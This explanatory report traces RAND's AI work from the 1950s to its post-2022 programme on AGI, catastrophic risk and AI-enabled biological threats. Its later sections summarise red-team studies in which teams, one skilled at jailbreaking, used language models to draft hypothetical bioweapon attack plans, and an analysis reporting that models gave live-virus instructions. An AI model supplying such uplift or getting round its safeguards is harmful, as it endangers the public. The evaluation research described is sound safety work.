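# RAND's work on artificial general intelligence and catastrophic AI risk since 2022

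## What is RAND, and how did it study AI before 2022?

RAND is an American nonprofit research organisation based in Santa Monica, California. It studies public policy for governments and other clients, on subjects from nuclear strategy to health insurance. Since 2022, when Jason Matheny became its president, it has built a large research programme on artificial general intelligence and the catastrophes that advanced AI might cause. RAND has worked on AI since the 1950s, when its researchers helped write the program usually considered the beginning of the field.

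The US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND in 1946, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to retain the civilian scientists who had worked on the war. Its first assignment was to design a satellite within three weeks. According to RAND's *Our History*, the project split from Douglas in 1948 and became an independent nonprofit. Its researchers went on to develop much of the theory of nuclear deterrence, and one of them, Paul Baran, devised a method of breaking messages into pieces, which the internet later adopted.

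Unlike most think tanks, RAND runs four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are privately run research centers with a long-term government sponsor. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* lists three of them: Project Air Force, which dates from 1948, the Army's Arroyo Center (1982) and the National Defense Research Institute (1984). The Department of Homeland Security sponsors the fourth. FFRDC status gives RAND's staff access that an ordinary contractor would not get, which RAND says includes government and supplier data, sensitive and proprietary information, personnel and facilities. In exchange, a center must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor and avoid conflicts of interest. According to RAND's *About NSRD*, the National Defense Research Institute's sponsors include the Joint Staff, the combatant commands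 and the defense intelligence agencies, so its analysts work close to the people who would have to act on their findings.

Most of RAND's money comes from the federal government, including agencies outside defence. InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation*, a page on a partisan watchdog site that repeats RAND's own figures, gives revenue of $356.2 million for fiscal year 2022. The Office of the Secretary of Defense and other national security agencies supplied $62.1 million of it, and the Department of Health and Human Services and related agencies supplied $55.7 million. Foundations, private donors, companies and allied governments also pay for research. RAND describes its topics as "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests", so a gap in its record on AI may mean that its researchers thought a question unimportant, or only that nobody had offered to fund work on it.

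### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. RAND's papers define AGI loosely, and their definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human intellectual ability.

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm large enough to set back a country or a civilisation. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would qualify, though humanity would survive it. Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. The wider literature often uses the term existential risk, which covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Evidence that AI is unlikely to kill everyone therefore does not show that it is unlikely to kill a great many people.

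Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It is one of several routes to catastrophe. Another is misuse, such as a terrorist using a model that is still under human control to help design a pathogen.

Compute is the processing power needed to train or run a model, in practice large numbers of specialised chips. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished system. Weights are stored as files, so anyone who copies the files has the model without paying to train it.

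### From the Logic Theorist to expert systems

Allen Newell began his career at RAND, where he programmed simulated air-defence environments that the organisation's Systems Research Laboratory used to study how teams behaved. In the mid-1950s he became interested in the computer as a possible model of thought and began working with J. C. Shaw, a RAND programmer, and Herbert Simon, a social scientist at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. RAND transferred Newell to Pittsburgh to be near Simon, and the two conceived the Logic Theorist there in December 1955. Feigenbaum writes in *Allen Newell* that people usually think of this program as the birth of artificial intelligence.

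The Logic Theorist was written to prove theorems in the propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". A computer can in principle find a proof by trying every permitted step, but the possibilities multiply so fast that this soon becomes impractical. The program therefore used heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising steps at the risk of missing a proof that exists. In January 1956, before it ran on a computer, Simon had his wife, his three children and some graduate students act it out, each with a card describing one component of the program. Shaw later got it working on RAND's computer in Santa Monica, where it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it found a new and better proof for one of them.

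Logic was incidental to the project, and Simon recalled that he chose *Principia* largely because a copy happened to be on his bookshelf. *The Logic Theory Machine*, the 1956 RAND paper in which Newell and Simon described the program, gave its purpose as understanding complex information-processing systems by specifying and building ones that use methods like those that people use. It is fairest to judge the program by that purpose, since a program by the logician Hao Wang soon proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics.

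For some years RAND was one of the main places for AI research. Its staff programmed a computer to play chess, tried to simulate ground combat, and wrote an early language-processing program to translate Russian. Six of the 20 chapters in the first scholarly book on AI, published in 1963, had already come out as RAND reports. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Fred Gruenberger, at RAND, thought the chess goal was too modest and wanted a program that could beat any human who might ever play. Simon also predicted something close to what people now call AGI: in "a visible future", the range of problems machines could handle would be "co-extensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

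RAND then brought in a sceptic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Brey (2001) relates that RAND recruited him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate Newell and Simon's research. Dreyfus gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964, and his paper followed in December 1965, with a notice that the views in it were his and not RAND's.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that early, dramatic success had repeatedly given way to unexpected difficulties in game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost its last official match, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in the decade after the first mechanical dictionary, and Dreyfus called the result the most unequivocal failure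 of the four fields.

His explanation was that people think in ways that step-by-step programs leave out. A chess player is dimly aware of the whole board, an ability Dreyfus called fringe consciousness, and so notices where to look, while a program has to search move by move. People can tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental, while a machine relies on trial and error. They can also tolerate ambiguity in a sentence without listing every possible reading. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four types and held that only two did not require these abilities. He thought progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only known prototype was the human brain.

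Newell and Simon attacked the report vigorously. Dreyfus was right about the ten-year predictions: with two years left before the chess deadline, no program could play even at amateur level. His larger claim, that digital computers were inadequate, has held up less well. Wollowski (2024), in lecture slides titled *Alchemy and AI*, revisited the four stagnant areas and rated neural networks, which learn from examples, ahead of humans in all of them except problem solving. Those networks run on digital computers, although Dreyfus might have seen some support for his view in their design, which loosely follows the brain.

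Both sides in this dispute were arguing about feasibility, not about what a machine with the range of the human mind might do to the people who built it. Dreyfus thought the only question one could reasonably discuss was to what extent a digital computer could show the simple intelligent behaviour of children and sometimes animals.

At RAND, it was the nuclear strategists who considered the idea of a computer causing a catastrophe. In the late 1950s one of them, Herman Kahn, described "doomsday machines", computers instructed to recognise an unacceptable provocation and retaliate automatically. He meant them as an example of how not to conduct nuclear strategy. His colleagues developed the idea of crisis stability, which means avoiding any action that could alarm the other side so much that it might use its nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, AI research at RAND moved towards practical tools. In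 *Artificial Intelligence*, Klahr and Waterman (1986) ended their history of this research with expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) and knowledge-based simulation.

### AI and nuclear war: the study of 2018

Machine learning took off in the 2010s, and between 2017 and 2020 RAND's researchers wrote about the policy questions it raised, including bias in algorithms, military uses of AI, deterrence, and how ready the Pentagon was to adopt the technology. The study most relevant to the later work combined RAND's long-standing interest in AI with its even older interest in nuclear strategy. Edward Geist, a historian of Russia, and Andrew Lohn, an engineer, asked how AI might make nuclear war more or less likely by 2040. Their study was part of a project called Security 2040, and RAND funded it with gifts from supporters and its own operating income rather than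 a government commission.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica and worked through four imagined crises, including a resurgent Russia and a collapsing North Korea that lashes out at its neighbours. Nineteen people met in San Francisco, of whom seven described themselves as being in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. The last group, 15 people in Arlington, Virginia, included officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department, and was asked how it would deal with the problems the earlier groups had raised.

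The discussion rests on the theory that nuclear peace depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. Russia and China rely heavily on missiles that move by road or rail because they are hard for an enemy to find. If AI could analyze satellite images and other sensor data well enough to track the launchers, the two countries would lose that confidence. A state that feared it was about to lose its missiles might fire them first.

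Participants agreed that AI could upset this balance but disagreed about how. Geist and Lohn sorted them into three camps and set out what each would expect under different futures for AI. The middle column below covers both a sudden jump in ability and steady progress, because Geist and Lohn thought the two would look much the same by 2040.

| Camp | AI far more capable than today's, but still fallible | Superintelligence |
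|---|---|---|
| Complacents | Too little data, and problems too complex, for even advanced AI to solve | Unlikely to exist, but would probably be safer than humans |
| Alarmists | Algorithms that barely work would alarm adversaries, and could fail in use | Inevitable eventually, and likely to destroy humanity on purpose or by accident |
| Subversionists | Adversaries could make AI fail, which might be catastrophic or might be reassuring | Resistant to subversion, and to human control as well |

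The subversionists' view draws on the fact that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a trained system misclassify it. An AI researcher at the second workshop argued that weaknesses of this kind are built into most machine learning. A state that believed it could fool the enemy's tracking system would go on trusting its own missiles, which is stabilising, but if it believed it could hide an attack from the enemy's warning system, it might be tempted to launch one.

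The argument rests mainly on two worked cases, the first of which is about the mobile launchers. Even if AI tells the attacker exactly where a launcher is, the launcher can drive off while the weapon is in flight. The attacker therefore has to cover every place it could have reached, an area that grows roughly with the square of the flight time. In an unpublished RAND model by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, covering one launcher at a flight time of ten minutes takes three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could be enough, and at flight times of a few minutes even conventional weapons might be.

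So better AI would not disarm Russia or China by itself, but it might if combined with weapons based close to their borders. Geist and Lohn therefore suggested verifiable agreements to keep such weapons at a distance. They also pointed out that the tracking system could be dangerous even if it didn't work, because an adversary only has to believe that it might. A system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that does.

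The other case is an AI adviser. Nobody in the study expected the United States to connect an AI directly to its launchers, but the authors thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 a system could play parts of military wargames at a superhuman level. Commanders would then be likely to treat its advice as equal to, or better than, that of human staff. Some participants could not imagine leaders letting a computer influence such decisions, while others easily could, and the difference seemed to follow age. Trust in the system may be misplaced. There has never been a nuclear exchange, so it would have no real data to train on (human advisers have the same problem), and an enemy would have strong reasons to corrupt the training data or stage events to mislead it. For instance, an enemy might find a pattern of launches and trajectories that the AI would classify as harmless while the missiles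 were on their way.

Geist and Lohn thought AI could reduce the danger as well as increase it. Participants expected the danger to be greatest just after AI first makes something possible, and to fall as the systems become more reliable. More dependable early warning could prevent a repeat of 1983, when a Soviet system malfunctioned and falsely reported an American attack. One subgroup proposed that an AI might itself become the arms control regime, monitoring compliance and ruling on violations without human input.

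The launcher case rests on a physical model and would hold under a wide range of views about AI. The other findings come from conversations among about 50 participants across the three meetings. Geist and Lohn could not name the participants, and they reported no probabilities or count of how many people belonged to each camp. They acknowledged that their AI engineers were probably more interested in safety than is typical in the field, so the complacent view may have been under-represented. The camps are best read as a summary of the arguments available in 2017, and the statements about 2040 as informed guesses.

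### What the study left aside

Some of the questions that RAND later studied at length had already come up. At the San Francisco workshop, participants discussed whether governments could control AI by controlling data, talent or processing power. Several of the AI researchers argued that the shortage of talent was temporary and that hardware might become the real constraint. Because few factories make the necessary chips, some kind of control regime might be possible, though many others doubted it. In Arlington, most participants were sceptical that arms control for AI was feasible or desirable. Many thought it would be impossible in practice or would require unacceptable measures, such as interning AI researchers.

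Geist and Lohn also discussed extinction, summarising the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that a machine able to improve itself might surpass human intelligence within hours or minutes, and would then either solve humanity's problems or destroy it. They reported that most AI experts did not seem to regard this as imminent or inevitable, though many of those who took it seriously thought it deserved attention even at low probability because so much was at stake. Geist and Lohn set the scenario aside as having "limited relevance" because they thought nuclear policy would make little difference to the outcome. A benevolent superintelligence would prevent nuclear war, and a malevolent one would have many ways to kill everyone besides nuclear strikes.

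This is a sound way to limit a study of nuclear strategy. It isn't an argument that the danger is small, and the authors didn't offer it as one. But it meant that they never asked how likely such an outcome was, what steps would lead to it, or what a government could do beforehand. Below the level of superintelligence, every danger they examined comes from people, either commanders who trust a system too much or enemies who trick it. They didn't consider an AI that is fallible and short of superintelligence, yet works against its operators' intentions. That April, in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, an article for a wider audience, Lohn and Geist (2018) called current AI "a far cry" from computers that turn against their creators.

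RAND's other large AI study of the period, *Military Applications of AI: Ethical Concerns in an Uncertain World* (Forrest Morgan and colleagues, 2020), was, judging by its title, about present and near-term weapons policy. Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation* page lists 25 RAND publications, of which only this study and the nuclear paper date from before 2022. The other 23 date from 2024 or 2025, and seven of those have AGI, extinction, loss of control or "rogue AI" in their titles. The list is an outsider's selection and clearly incomplete (it has nothing from the 1950s, for example), so the proportions are only a rough guide to how far RAND's attention had moved.

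## Who led the change, and how was the work organised?

Jason Matheny became RAND's sixth president on 5 July 2022, and its work on AGI and catastrophic risk grew after he arrived. He had written about human extinction fifteen years earlier, and had since worked on dangers from biology and AI in the intelligence agencies and the White House. His background explains some parts of RAND's new direction better than others, and several of the people who ran the work had quite different backgrounds.

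### Jason Matheny before RAND

Matheny went to college in Chicago hoping to become an architect and work on affordable housing. According to RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022), a profile from his first weeks in the job, he switched to public health after finding a World Bank report in the library about vaccine-preventable diseases, which were killing about 2.5 million people a year, most of them children. He was working on HIV prevention in India when he heard that scientists had made the polio virus in a test tube. Some of his colleagues had spent decades eradicating smallpox, and it seemed only a matter of time before someone could rebuild that virus in a basement.

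Matheny began reading about biotechnology and risk, and kept coming across Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Matheny guessed Marshall's email address and wrote to him. Marshall replied and offered to meet him in Washington, which was Matheny's introduction to national security.

He also trained as a health economist. An early Lifeboat Foundation biography, *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*, describes him as a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University who worked on the risks of biological weapons and pandemics at the Center for Biosecurity. Health economists routinely compare the costs of different ways to save a life. Matheny wanted to do the same for ways to protect humanity from extinction, and wondered why so few people had. He suggested that extinction may have seemed impossible or inevitable, or that the philosophical problems may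 have looked too hard.

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Matheny argued that human extinction may be very improbable and still be well worth preventing, because the expected value of preventing it (the benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it) is so high. Extinction would cost the lives of everyone who would otherwise have been born, as well as those of people now alive. Suppose, for illustration, that ten billion people would live in each of the next thousand centuries. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save ten million lives on average.

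Matheny applied this argument to an asteroid large enough to end humanity, and estimated that halving the chance of such an impact this century would be worth far more than it cost. The argument is easier to apply to asteroids because astronomers can estimate how often large ones strike. There is no comparable record for engineered pandemics or AI, so anyone who applies the argument to them has to guess both the probability and how much a given policy would change it.

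The argument also depends on a claim about value. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all the loss comes with the first 99 per cent if only the present generation counts, but most of it comes with the last one per cent if every generation counts equally, because nobody would be left to have descendants. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective*, Alexandrie and Eden call this the long-run argument and trace Matheny's asteroid estimate and later work on climate change and pandemics to it. They question whether it makes extinction a special case, since bed nets against malaria also affect how many people exist.

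Matheny soon returned to the subject for a wider audience in *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction* (Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković, 2008), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Nick Bostrom directed, listed the article among its publications. RAND's announcement of Matheny's appointment (2022) lists Oxford, the World Bank and Princeton among his former employers.

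He then joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds ambitious research for the US intelligence agencies. He first worked on better ways to detect biological weapons. Later he ran IARPA's Office of Anticipating Surprise, where he oversaw an experiment that pooled tens of thousands of ordinary people's predictions about world events. He became its director in 2015.

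From then on, he worked more on AI. In 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government on what the technology meant for defence. He was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that studies risks from AI and other new technologies. In 2021 he joined the Biden White House, where he led policy on technology and national security.

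The search committee considered nearly 200 people before choosing Matheny. Michael Leiter, who chairs RAND's board and once directed the National Counterterrorism Center, praised Matheny's vision, research experience and "innovative mindset". Leiter did not mention AI in his public remarks, so the board may have wanted a technologist with government experience without having an AGI programme in mind.

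### The priorities of August 2022

In the profile, which RAND published on 4 August 2022, Matheny said his priorities were to make democracies more competitive, prevent technological disaster, and counter "Truth Decay", RAND's name for the declining role of facts and analysis in public life. He also mentioned domestic problems, including people left behind in education and health, an ageing population and climate change.

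On competition, he said that RAND's specialists in economics, languages and politics had known more about the Soviet Union during the Cold War than any other Americans, and he wanted the same depth on China. As an example of a dangerous technology, he said that someone could synthesise a new virus for $100,000, while developing a vaccine cost more than $1 billion, and that nobody knew how to fix this 10,000-to-1 imbalance between attack and defence. He did not single out AI or AGI.

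He did mention extinction when asked what he hoped people would remember him for. He said reducing its risk by ".00000001 percent or greater", and added, "Hopefully greater." This follows from the 2007 argument. Taken as percentage points, the figure is one chance in ten billion, which would save less than one life on average among the eight billion people now alive, so the ambition is serious only for someone who also counts the people who might live later.

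### The people who ran the work

Jeff Alstott's career is the closest to Matheny's. According to SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a biography from a conference on AI in Singapore, he managed research at IARPA on AI, biosecurity and forecasting. He then worked in both of the White House offices where Matheny had led policy, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He has a Cambridge doctorate on complex networks and has published on animal behaviour and computational neuroscience. At RAND he became founding director of the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP). It is reasonable to infer from their overlapping careers that Matheny recruited him.

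Others with an intelligence background hold posts below the most senior level. RAND's profile *Tahira Nisa Mammen*, for instance, describes a leader of its AI security team who spent 20 years at the National Security Agency and set up the agency's AI Security Center in 2023. Another profile, *Hila Levy*, describes an associate director of the division who commands an Air Force Reserve intelligence squadron and is also a zoologist.

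The other leaders fit the pattern less well. Sella Nevo, who ran the Meselson Center, came from Google, where he had led flood forecasting work. Joel Predd, an engineer, had worked at RAND since well before Matheny arrived. He and Jim Mitre wrote RAND's best-known paper on AGI and national security.

Mitre's background is in defence planning. He was working on Wall Street on 11 September 2001, left finance, and co-founded a private organisation that researches terrorism. He then spent more than a decade in senior Pentagon posts. He was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy and later helped set up the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. At RAND he directed a defence policy programme and the division that houses the AGI work.

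Mitre's reasons for studying AGI, which he gave in the RAND interview *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), were also more practical than Matheny's. He said he did not know how AI would develop over the next five years, but people at the forefront of the field thought AGI might be close, he found this plausible, and the consequences would be large enough to justify preparing. He also thought that technologists who warned about AI were "a little out of their depth" on national security, while many security specialists did not know where the technology was going. As in the 2007 paper, the argument is for acting on an uncertain danger because the stakes are high. But Mitre's concern was that the US government would be unprepared, and his case does not depend on any view about the value of future generations.

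Matan Chorev, a diplomat and strategist, took over the division on 12 March 2026, two months after Mitre was promoted. According to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026), he had been principal deputy director of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff and joined RAND in March 2025. In an August 2026 interview with RAND, he compared the division's task to that of RAND's founders, who had to work out what nuclear weapons meant for strategy. He saw an important difference in that governments do not control AI as they controlled the bomb. He also thought that failing to prepare could be catastrophic for humanity as well as for American security.

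Of the six people most responsible for the work, only Matheny and Alstott clearly came from biosecurity and intelligence. Mitre's early research on terrorism was close to intelligence work. More of the leaders had worked on national security in the US government, which is a common background at RAND and probably was before 2022 too.

Matheny is still president. Mitre became senior vice president and chief research officer on 12 January 2026 (RAND, 2026), so he sets priorities for all of RAND's US-based research. Nevo and Predd each direct a center in Chorev's division. Alstott was still leading TASP in April 2025, but TASP is no longer a separate center, and RAND's *Staff* does not list him among the leaders of the center that replaced it.

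### The division and its centers

The work on AGI belongs to Global and Emerging Risks, one of seven research divisions listed in RAND's *Leadership*. The division covers AI, biological threats, climate change and competition between states. It is not one of the four federally funded centers, so no government sponsor has the standing role in it that the Air Force has in Project Air Force. RAND's general page on the division gives no founding date, but by 2024 RAND was publishing reports under the names of the division and its first two centers.

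TASP studied how technologies with both civilian and military uses, mainly AI and biotechnology, change global competition and the threats that countries face. A RAND job advertisement, *Operations and Senior Project Manager, TASP Center*, gives the center's aim as improving the competitiveness and security of the United States, its allies and the world. TASP also ran a fellowship programme. The Meselson Center had a narrower purpose, which RAND's 2025 advertisement *AI / Bio Senior Research Project Manager for the Meselson Center* defines as improving the security of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) and reducing biological threats. Its reports included one on protecting model weights from theft and another on preventing mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, which might endanger people, animals and plants.

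The two centers overlapped considerably because both worked on AI and biology. They merged on 1 October 2025 to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND said the merger was meant to combine policy analysis with technical expertise. The newsletter that announced it also reported new work on AI tools for biology, physical protection against pandemics, and how the United States could find enough electricity for AI data centers by 2030. The electricity study's recommendations would help companies build more AI, so the division does more than warn about the technology.

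CAST has eight research areas, according to RAND. Three are biological: the misuse of AI in biology, resilience to outbreaks, and mirror life. The others are AI security, compute, energy, technology policy, and an attempt to build AI analysts that can do some of the center's research. CAST also runs Canary, an initiative with METR to evaluate the risks of frontier models. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

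The available staff figures cover only part of CAST. When RAND advertised for someone to lead its AI security research, it described two teams with at least 15 researchers between them and a portfolio of 15 to 30 people. AI security is one of eight areas, so the whole center is probably a good deal larger, but the advertisement gives no total.

The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI began as an initiative and had become a center by 20 October 2025, when RAND credited it under that name in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami*, a paper about a game on how AGI might affect relations between states. Its researchers study what an AGI could do for a country's power, whether plans for using it are feasible, and what governments should prepare now. They work partly through "Day After" games, in which players acting as officials respond to a crisis that has already begun. RAND's *Center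 for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds, though that figure doesn't show how many people work there.

By mid-2026 the division had these main parts, with the directors that RAND lists:

| Part of the division | Led by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Center on AI, Security, and Technology | Sella Nevo | AI security, compute, biology and technology policy |
| Center for the Geopolitics of AGI | Joel Predd | What AGI would mean for security and relations between states |
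| China Research Center | Jude Blanchette | China |
| Center for Analysis of U.S. Grand Strategy | Miranda Priebe | Options for American foreign policy |
| Forecasting Initiative | Marie Jones and Anthony Vassalo | Forecasting |
| Pardee Center | Nidhi Kalra | Long-range global policy |

Some of these parts are older than Matheny's presidency. For example, RAND launched the grand strategy center in February 2020 with a grant from the Charles Koch Institute (RAND, 2020). The division therefore combined existing and new work, and RAND already knew how to set up a research center with a donor's money.

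### Did Matheny cause the change?

The best evidence that leadership caused the change is the order of events. Matheny, RAND's president, published on extinction in 2007 and named technological disaster as a priority for RAND in August 2022. He therefore already believed that technology could cause a catastrophe when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought language models to the general public, on 30 November 2022.

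RAND's biological work also fits this explanation. A president who had spent years on biological weapons would have had good reason to want research on respirators and mirror life, while an organisation reacting only to chatbots would have had little. The Covid-19 pandemic weakens this evidence, because it had just given people another reason to think about outbreaks.

The focus on AGI is harder to attribute to him. He didn't mention it in 2022, and Mitre explained his own work on it in 2025 by referring to what the developers of the most advanced models were saying. Better models are probably why a general worry about dangerous technology became a specific programme on AGI. They would have pushed any large research organisation some way in that direction, and would have pushed RAND further than most because of its history in computing and defence.

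Demand from government is another possible cause. RAND's 2025 job advertisement *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist* lists the White House and the British government among the users of TASP's research. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) posted on its website a letter to Matheny objecting that RAND had "an outsized role" in drafting President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped, while a spokesperson had mentioned initial recommendations for some provisions.

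The way RAND pays for the work suggests that officials hadn't asked it to build centers to provide this advice, although they evidently wanted it by 2023. RAND describes much of CAST's research, and the AGI center as a whole, as "independently initiated", meaning that it chose the questions itself instead of answering a client's request. It says that it relies on philanthropy for questions that may be too big, complex or new for its clients. Government interest probably helped the centers grow and gave their researchers an audience.

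Donor funding is the strongest alternative to leadership as an explanation for the change. The division's supporters include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Longview, Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, several of whom have links to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about extinction. Without such money, RAND could hardly have run a large programme that no client had commissioned. Gifts had already helped pay for the 2018 study of AI and nuclear war, and a donor had funded the grand strategy center. The new donors enabled RAND to do far more donor-funded work, on subjects that mattered to them.

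The donors' influence is difficult to separate from Matheny's, because each made the other more effective. Donors who cared about human extinction had good reason to trust a president who had written about it, and he had good reason to approach them. The public record shows the sequence of events, his stated aims and the main sources of money, but not what a different president would have done with the same offers after ChatGPT. Such a president would probably still have expanded RAND's research on AI and national security, where its clients and existing staff were already interested. Human extinction is much less likely to have become a research topic.

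## What did RAND find on AI and biological weapons?

RAND's conclusions about AI and biological weapons have changed since 2023. Its researchers tested the language models available that summer and found that they gave people planning an attack no measurable help beyond what the internet offered. By 2025, two authors writing for RAND had argued that newer models could already guide someone through developing a weapon, and in 2026 its staff reported that AI agents could operate some specialised biological software. In later work, RAND researchers treat engineered pathogens as a possible cause of human extinction, and non-experts acquiring weapons of mass destruction as a security problem that AGI could create.

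### The red-team study of 2023

A red team is a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. RAND published an interim report on its biological red-team study in October 2023 and the results in January 2024. Until then, much of the worry about chatbots and bioweapons rested on anecdotes about alarming answers, which matter much less if the same information is on a public health website. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) therefore compared whole attack plans, some written with a language model and some without.

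Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios, in which the attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Twelve teams of three researchers played the attackers, with three teams on each scenario. On each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B" (the report does not identify them). The teams were assigned at random. Each team was supposed to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Teams had seven weeks to write their plans, with at most 80 hours of work per member.

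Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged the biology and four judged the operation. They scored each plan in advance, met for two days to hear the reasons for the highest and lowest scores, and then rescored the plans. The final "viability" score was the geometric mean of the biology and operation scores, which is the square root of their product. This penalises a plan that is strong in one part but unworkable in the other. For example, scores of 5 and 1 give a viability of 2.2, while two scores of 3 give 3.0, though both pairs have an ordinary average of 3.

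| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, 0.22 points lower than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score.

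Judging by the chat logs and interviews, the models seem to have helped so little because LLM A refused many detailed questions, and LLM B's answers took time to check. LLM A's users went back to search engines, while LLM B answered more readily. Mouton and colleagues found some troubling answers in the logs, but judged that these generally repeated information that was already easy to find online.

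### What the null result can show

With only twelve teams, the study could have detected a change of about one point in viability. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would have needed ten times as many teams to establish a difference as small as 0.22 points. Their published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The result is therefore decent evidence against a large improvement in planning, but compatible with a modest one. An extra 0.8 points would have raised the average plan from about 3.5 to 4.3, still well short of satisfactory.

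Differences between the teams probably hid any small effect of the models. Mouton and colleagues added three teams to one scenario, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) and scored 5.24, the highest in the study. That score seems to have come from the team's careful reading of published research, not from the model. It is also somewhat inflated, because the team's plan did not go through the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, the quality of the team seems to have mattered much more than access to a model.

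Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the models available in summer 2023. Their comparison of teams with and without a model does not support a conclusion this strong, because failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. The low scores of the teams with a model are better evidence, but the teams without one also scored low, so the time limit or the difficulty of the task may have been the cause. Elsewhere the researchers are more careful, and state that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

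The study also had limits that adding more teams would not have fixed. It covered only planning, and the laboratory work would probably be harder. It did not test models without safeguards or models trained further for the purpose. It also did not measure how far the 2023 models fell short, so it could not be used to predict whether the next generation would too.

The historical record supports the view that biological attacks are difficult. Of 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering about 50 years, only 36 (about 0.02 per cent) used a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths was zero. The report mistakenly gives the percentage as 0.0001. Nearly all of these attacks took place before language models existed, so they can't show whether AI makes biological attacks easier.

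### The case that newer models raise the risk

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Brent and McKelvey posted it as a preprint in June 2025, and RAND published its edition on 31 December. The paper is part of a RAND series of perspectives on policy questions, so it is closer to an argument than to an experiment like the red-team study.

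Brent and McKelvey mainly disputed the belief that tacit knowledge protects us. Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice or by watching others and cannot easily put into words, such as judging by eye whether a culture of cells is healthy. If making a pathogen depends on such skill, a chatbot that only supplies text should not help a novice much. They thought safety assessments relied too heavily on this assumption and on inadequate benchmarks (standard tests of what a model knows or can do), and so created a false sense of security.

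The researchers gave two kinds of evidence. The first was historical, and included the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb, as well as past efforts to write down the steps of work on viruses. From these they listed what a technical project needs to succeed, and argued that language models can put these things into words. The second came from conversations with three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the production of a live virus as a test case. The researchers reported that the models gave accurate instructions, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon.

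Models improved a great deal between the summer of 2023 and late 2024, which explains part of the disagreement with the red-team study. Mouton and colleagues had warned that their finding might not last.

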